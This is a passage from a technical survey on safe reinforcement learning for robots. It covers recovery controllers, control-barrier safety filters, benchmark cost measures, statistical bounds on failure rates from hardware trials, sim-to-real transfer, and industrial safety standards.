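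If the recovery controller always takes the same action in a given state and the critic is exact, that action's average advantage is zero, so its pushes on the policy cancel out. Critic error stops them from cancelling. If the critic's value for the current state alone is 1 too high, the advantage is −1 and the push is +160, towards higher speed. The recovery controller takes over near danger, where critics are least reliable. A recovery controller whose action in a given state varies randomly can bias the update even when the critic is exact.

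The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each step by the actor's probability of the action divided by the recovery controller's. This doesn't work if the recovery controller is deterministic, because it then has no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues tried a capped version with a random recovery controller, and it lost 40% of the reward on Ant.

Their own method, SafeExplorer, leaves the recovery steps out of the actor's gradient:

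∇J = E[sum of Âₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the steps where the actor was in control]

The rewards and failures during a takeover still count towards the advantages of earlier steps, so the actor learns from having caused the takeover. The recovery steps need no gradient term, because changing the actor's weights does not change what the recovery controller does.

SafeExplorer adds two further parts:

- During a takeover, it replaces the critic's estimates with values calculated from the outcome. If the robot returns to the safe region after k steps, the value at the start of the takeover is γᵏ times the critic's estimate for the state it returns to. After 20 steps at γ = 0.99, for example, an estimate of 100 becomes 82.
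- The actor imitates the recovery controller's actions, but only from takeovers that succeeded.

The gradient formula assumes that the recovery controller stays fixed and that the state alone determines when it takes over. The calculated values are exact only if the robot and the recovery controller behave deterministically and the critic is right about the state where the takeover ends. The formula also maximises the joint return of the actor and the recovery controller, so it suits a robot that keeps using its recovery controller. PPO's clipping and the imitation term also introduce some bias.

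Daneshmand and colleagues trained simulated robots with ten seeds per method. The Go1 is a four-legged robot made by Unitree.

| Method | Falls in training, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Final reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
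| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer had 21 to 255 times fewer falls than PPO, not counting the falls from training the recovery controller. With those falls counted, it had 21 times fewer on HalfCheetah, 2.0 times fewer on Ant and 2.8 times fewer on Go1. Someone who already has a recovery controller would get the larger benefit.

The corrected gradient alone doesn't explain these results. With an ordinary learned critic, it gave the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. On Ant, where 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall, imitating only successful recoveries made the biggest difference. A recovery controller can also be too weak to use. On Walker2D, the robot fell about three times as often with weak controllers as with plain PPO.

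### CBF-RL and a humanoid without a run-time filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter in training so that the robot can later do without it. A control barrier function corrects each proposal in simulation, and the reward gains a safety term:

min(amount by which the proposal meets the barrier condition, 0) + exp(−|proposal − correction|²/σ²) − 1

The term is zero for a safe proposal and negative for an unsafe one. With a speed cap of 0.5 m/s and σ = 0.5, it is −0.14 for a proposal of 0.6 m/s and −0.87 for 0.9 m/s. The robot drives at the same speed in both cases, but the reward is now higher for the safer proposal.

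The filter has to be fast, because training uses 4,096 simulated robots. With a single barrier condition, the corrected action has a simple formula, so the program does not have to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on a simple navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Used in training | Filter on at run time | Filter off at run time |
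|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it. Adding a safety reward removed most of that dependence. When run without the filter, a policy trained with the safety reward alone did almost as well as one trained with both. Adding the filter to training helped more when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, with a success rate of 91.7% compared with 87.6% for the reward alone. The filter also prevented safety violations during training.

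The researchers then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on hardware without a filter. It located obstacles with a camera and changed its speed to avoid them, even when the command would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without sensing the terrain. On indoor stairs 0.3 m high, a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy went up and down. Yang and colleagues do not give a failure rate, so these trials show that the approach can work on a humanoid but not how reliably.

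### Keeping the filter or dropping it

Yang and colleagues drop the run-time filter because a humanoid has little computing time to spare and only a noisy estimate of its own state. An even stronger reason on the stairs is that their barrier function measures the distance from the foot to the next stair, which is available in simulation but which the robot cannot sense.

The reasons are weaker for obstacles because the robot already estimates their positions, and the policy relies on those noisy estimates as much as a filter would. In the navigation task, turning the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues for keeping the same filter during both training and deployment, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid needless corrections.

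A robot that works near people should keep a filter for any hazard it can measure reliably, even if its policy rarely needs correcting. If it cannot measure a hazard, training with a simulated filter and a safety reward is a reasonable substitute, but it provides no separate check on the policy's mistakes.

A filter also covers only the limits it encodes. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters*, the filter for a simulated quadrotor prevented every violation of the limits it encoded, but the policy broke other limits in 6% to 13% of steps. Adding a penalty for breaking any of the limits, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, reduced these violations to zero.

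### Choices in practice

The training program should log both the proposed and the executed action at every step. The method determines which one it uses for learning.

| Method | Action to learn from |
|---|---|
| TD3 or SAC, filter as environment | Proposed, including the next action in the critic's target |
| TD3 or SAC, filter as policy | Executed, with the next action also filtered |
| PPO with a filter that corrects single steps | Proposed, with its probability under the actor |
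| PPO with a recovery controller | The actor's own actions; mark recovery steps and leave them out of the actor's gradient |
| Learned model of the robot's motion | Executed |

The simplest starting point is to store the policy's proposed actions and treat the filter as part of the environment, because the learning algorithm stays the same. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model and, as in the table, stores proposed actions for training the policy and executed actions for training the model.

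A small penalty on the filter's corrections is usually worth trying, with two or three weights and several seeds. For a deterministic actor, the penalty need not reduce the best achievable reward, because the actor can propose the corrected action itself. A stochastic actor has to keep its average action further from the limit, because the filter corrects half of its actions if the average is exactly at the limit. Tests of the critic's accuracy should keep the filter on and include the penalty in the measured return.

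The log should record the share of steps with a correction, the average size of the correction and the share of steps under recovery control. Splitting these figures by type of hazard helps, as does recording them separately for test runs without exploration noise. If corrections stay frequent while the return does not improve, the engineer should vary the policy's proposed action in a few states and check whether the critic's estimate changes. A falling correction rate is a good sign only if measured violations stay low, since a filter that misses hazards also makes few corrections.

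Running a policy without the filter it trained with can be dangerous. In the speed example, an actor that has settled on proposing 0.9 m/s would drive at that speed, where the true cost is 16.2 and the limit is 5. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that removing the filter sharply reduced performance on the simulated drone unless the penalty was large.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
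|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

When trained with the weight that worked best with the filter on, the drone could barely fly its path with the filter off. Weights of 10 and 100 preserved the return without the filter, but the drone still broke its constraints. A good return without the filter therefore doesn't show that the robot can stay within its constraints without it.

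## Testing the controller and deciding whether it is safe enough

A cost critic that missed a danger in training will miss it again if an engineer uses it to evaluate the finished policy. The test should instead count observable events: falls, collisions, time steps over a limit and operator interventions. It should also run the complete system as it will operate, including any safety filter. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even a change in control rate or observation history alters the system being tested.

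### What benchmarks measure

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used set of simulated tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding danger zones, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects. In the speed tasks, a running robot must stay below a set speed. Each violation usually adds a cost of 1 per step, and the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, so a policy can pass while hitting something in every episode. Ji and colleagues divide cost by this limit, so a score of 0.8 means an average cost of 20.

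*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) kept the limit of 25 but moved the simulation to graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. None of the seven safe learning methods tested was best across all eight tasks. Only PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed within the limit on every task at the two harder levels, but its rewards were low. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they judge safety only by expected total cost.

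Like the stop-and-sprint robot, a policy can meet an average limit and still have very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this by running each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaging the cost of the worst ten. All results below meet the average cost limit of 25. OQ-SAC is their variant of SAC, whose cost critic estimates bad outcomes.

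| Method and task | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, navigation to a goal | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| SAC with multiplier, pushing a box | 8 | 76 | 0.0 |
| OQ-SAC, pushing a box | 20 | 204 | −0.1 |
| OQ-SAC, Walker2d with speed limit | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,617 |
| OQ-SAC, HalfCheetah with speed limit | 0 | 0 | 2,868 |

The worst tenth of CPO's episodes accounted for almost three-quarters of its cost. No method in the study brought the worst tenth of its episodes within the cost limit on a navigation task, but several did so on the speed tasks while still earning a high return.

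For collisions, the most useful figure is the share of episodes with any violation. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) reports this figure over 100 test episodes. The size of the violations matters too. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method exceeded its cost limit on the Ant task in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and another exceeded it in 36% of episodes, by about 6 each time. The average excess over all episodes was therefore the same.

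Task success matters here too, as it did for the robots that avoided all cost by never pressing the button. In the hardest driving task of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a new method lowered the rate of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% for the older method, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly moved.

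### Violations during training and afterwards

A low final cost does not mean that training was safe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety-Gymnasium's predecessor, therefore report the cost rate as well, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last T steps, the average training episode met the limit d when

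cost rate × T ≤ d

With T = 1,000 and d = 25, the cost rate can reach 0.025, which allows a total cost of 25,000 over a million training steps.

The two measures can rank methods differently. Ray and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier to PPO and to TRPO, an earlier trust-region method. The TRPO version exceeded the limit by less at the end of training but had a higher cost rate during training. Both differences were small, and the study used three seeds per task. The cost rate also doesn't show when costs occur, since a policy whose cost swings between 0 and 50 scores the same as one that stays at 25.

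If the robot learns on hardware, the reviewer needs both sets of figures. If it keeps learning after delivery, tests of the delivered policy do not cover the policies it learns later.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

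1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A robot with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Running time at 10 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.8 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 83 hours |

To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires about 47,000 trials.

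Hardware tests are usually much smaller. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robot manipulation are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26% after 10 trials or 5% after 60. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a pre-deployment test that requires gripping robots to have no collisions, succeed in at least 92% of grasps and meet three other thresholds. The zero-collision requirement means little unless the test also fixes the number of trials.

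The formula fails if the trials are not independent. *Physical AI* mentions shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as possible causes of dependence. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, each job starts from the state the previous job left, so uncertainty calculations must either treat each whole run as one unit or account for the dependence between jobs. If the floor alone determines whether the robot falls, 60 trials on three floors count as only three trials, and three trials without a fall give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

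The sample size also has to be counted in the units the claim is about. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) advises counting objects instead of trials when the claim is about unfamiliar objects. By the same reasoning, a claim about how the controller performs across homes requires testing it in many homes.

When collisions are rare, it helps to record how close the robot comes to people as well as whether it hits them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which establishing a difference between two policies took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score. A robot that usually passes people at 0.6 m but sometimes at 0.1 m deserves attention even if it has not hit anyone. The bound on collisions is still necessary when the average distance is good.

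### Pooled runs and chosen winners

Training the same method three times produces three different policies. Keswani and colleagues, for example, tested FOCAL on three training runs with 20 episodes each. If all 60 episodes were free of failures, the bound of 4.9% would apply to the average failure rate of the three policies. But a company deploys only one of them, and the bound on that policy's failure rate, based on its own 20 episodes, would be 13.9%.

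An average below the cost limit can also hide a training run that exceeds it. OQ-SAC's worst-tenth cost on Walker2d averaged 10.7 over five runs, against a limit of 25, but it was 28.3 in one of them.

Test results also mislead when they are used to choose the best run. Suppose ten policies each fail 5% of the time, and an engineer tests each one 20 times. Any one policy has a 36% chance of a clean record, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten has one. If the engineer deploys that policy, its clean record is very weak evidence that the policy is safe. Testing the chosen policy on new trials avoids this problem. The trial count should also restart from zero after the engineer chooses a checkpoint or filter threshold, or repairs a policy that failed.

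Judging a method still requires training it several times with different random seeds. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark extended about 90% either side of the average score. With five seeds, it extended about 22%. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

### From simulation to the robot

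A simulator with 4,096 robots can run 30,000 episodes in eight rounds, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated robot.

A critic can predict returns in the simulator perfectly and still mislead the actor about the real robot. Suppose the simulated floor has too much grip. A long stride earns a return of 100 in simulation but 40 on the real floor, and a short stride earns 80 on both. A critic that estimates 100 and 80 passes every accuracy check in the simulator, but it teaches the actor to take long strides, which do worse on the real floor. Training tends to exploit simulator faults as well as critic errors, because both can make a poor action look good.

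The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics from episode to episode. If two-thirds of the simulated floors were slippery, the long stride would average only 60, and the actor would choose the short one. But if only 1% were slippery, the long stride would average 99.4, and the actor would still choose it. Randomisation therefore helps with common differences that the engineer thought to vary, but much less with rare ones.

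Measured values are better than guessed ones. *Air Learning* (2019) measured how long a drone's onboard computer took to run the policy and trained with the same delays. This cut the difference in flight time between running the policy on a desktop computer and running it onboard from 37.73% to 0.5%.

Randomisation is also useful in testing. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides repeatable disturbances to a robot's commands, measurements and mass properties, so an engineer can test two controllers under exactly the same conditions. The disturbances should cover a wider range in testing than in training, so that the engineer learns where the controller starts to fail.

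*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes how to combine a few hardware trials with many simulated ones while keeping a valid confidence interval. The number of hardware trials this saves depends on how well the real and simulated results agree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a similar method that saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials if paired real and simulated results are strongly correlated, and none if they are unrelated. This correlation is hard to establish for rare accidents, because a few hardware trials without failures provide no real failures to compare with the simulated ones.

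### Staged trials and hardware limits

Hardware trials should begin where a failure does little harm:

1. Test the robot in a harness or with a padded dummy, at low speed.
2. Let it move freely in an empty, fenced area.
3. Add trained staff who can stop it, still at low speed.
4. Raise the speed in steps and repeat the earlier tests at each step.

The engineer should set the number of trials and the pass mark for each stage in advance. An operator's intervention should count as a failure unless the recordings show that the robot would have been safe without it, because otherwise a bad controller could pass with the help of an alert operator.

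Torque and speed limits in the motor drives and mechanical stops on the joints work whatever the policy outputs. They should stay in place after testing. The torque and speed limits should not run in the same program as the policy, because one software fault could then disable both the policy and the limits.

Few papers on learned robot controllers report useful counts of hardware trials and failures. Recovery RL reports only three runs in its surgical-robot test, and CBF-RL gives no failure rate for its humanoid trials.

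### A probabilistic guarantee on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues tried to carry a safety guarantee from training through to hardware. Their method, RSGF-RL, checks each change to the policy much as a control barrier function checks a robot's commands. Let V be the estimated amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit (negative if it is within the limit), g the gradient of V, and ξ a proposed direction of change in the actor's weights. The condition is

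αV + g·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

The program uses the PPO update if it meets the condition, and otherwise moves in the closest direction that does. The constants α and β set how quickly the policy may approach its limit and how strongly the condition restricts large changes.

For a policy that starts out safe, the guarantee's margin for exceeding the limit is

cost bias + ε + (gradient bias + ε)²/(2α(β − Lh))

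where ε is the sampling error, h is the largest step size and L bounds how quickly the gradient of the true cost can change. In the humanoid experiments, α was 0.00002 and β was 1, so the last term is at least 25,000 times the squared gradient error. A gradient error of just 0.01 makes it 2.5. The stated aim was a violation in at most 10% of episodes, so a margin of this size is useless.

The constraint used in training also differs from the safety requirement. Directly limiting the probability of a violation tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues limited a discounted total cost instead. Their formula for converting that limit into a bound on the probability of a violation depends on the discount and the episode length. For a ten-second humanoid episode of 500 steps at a discount of 0.99, the bound is about 3, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Without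 discounting, the bound would be the intended 10%.

The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned three skills:

- walking, with limits on its height and tilt and on where its weight rested on its feet
- squatting, with its base at least 0.4 m above the ground
- crawling, with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m

Over five seeds, RSGF-RL broke the limits much less often than ordinary PPO. In squatting, it was also safer than CPO and than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary PPO with a safety penalty did about as well, but only when the penalty's weight was well chosen.

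A simulated Crazyflie drone learned to reach changing targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. Its violation rate stayed low throughout training, while ordinary PPO achieved a higher return but was less safe. Both simulations randomised the physics, including pushes, friction and sensor errors for the humanoid and thrust, drag and delays for the drone.

The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The drone avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These trials show that the policies can work on hardware, but Mestres and colleagues do not give the number of hardware runs, falls or collisions, so the trials cannot be used to bound the failure rate.

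Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet their theory's conditions on the number of episodes and the step size. The learned critics, the repeated PPO updates and a shortcut in the discounting also add bias, on which they have no tight bound. They say the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

### What safety standards expect

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. It treats stopping and speed limiting as safety functions that must work reliably even if the rest of the controller fails. During manual operation at reduced speed, for example, the robot's tool may move at no more than 0.25 m/s. Where people and robots share a space, one accepted method is to keep enough distance for the robot to stop before contact. If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot takes 0.5 seconds to react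 and stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time, and the separation must also allow for the robot's own movement and any sensing error.

A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades the reliability of such functions. At performance level d, which is common for industrial robots, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 300 years for one robot. Engineers instead rely on redundant circuits, fault detection and known component failure rates. A learned critic has no such failure data, so it should not be the only thing that stops the robot.

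An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely by engaging its brakes and cutting its power, but a standing humanoid may fall if it does the same. Its safe stop may have to be a controlled crouch, which depends on the balance controller and needs its own tests.

### What a reviewer should ask for

| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| The safety requirement | Does it limit an average, a probability or every step, and does this suit the harm? |
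| The tested system | Are the policy, filter, control rate and hardware the ones that will be deployed? |
| Raw counts | How many trials, falls, collisions and interventions were there, and what is the upper bound on each rate? |
| Independence | How many different places, people, objects and days do the trials cover? |
| Selection | Did the final policy pass new trials after the last choice or repair? |
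| Bad episodes | What were the violation rate, the worst tenth and the single worst case? |
| Task success | Did the robot do its job, or stay safe by hardly moving? |
| Training record | If the robot learned on hardware, how many violations occurred while it did? |
| Critic and filter | Do measured returns support the cost critic near hazards, and how many dangerous actions did the filter miss? |
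| Simulation | Which physical properties varied, and do simulated and real results agree? |
| Guarantees | Which assumptions does each theorem make, and who checked them on this robot? |
| Emergency functions | Do the stop and the speed limit work with the policy switched off or faulty? |
| Changes after approval | Which changes to software, hardware or surroundings require a new test? |
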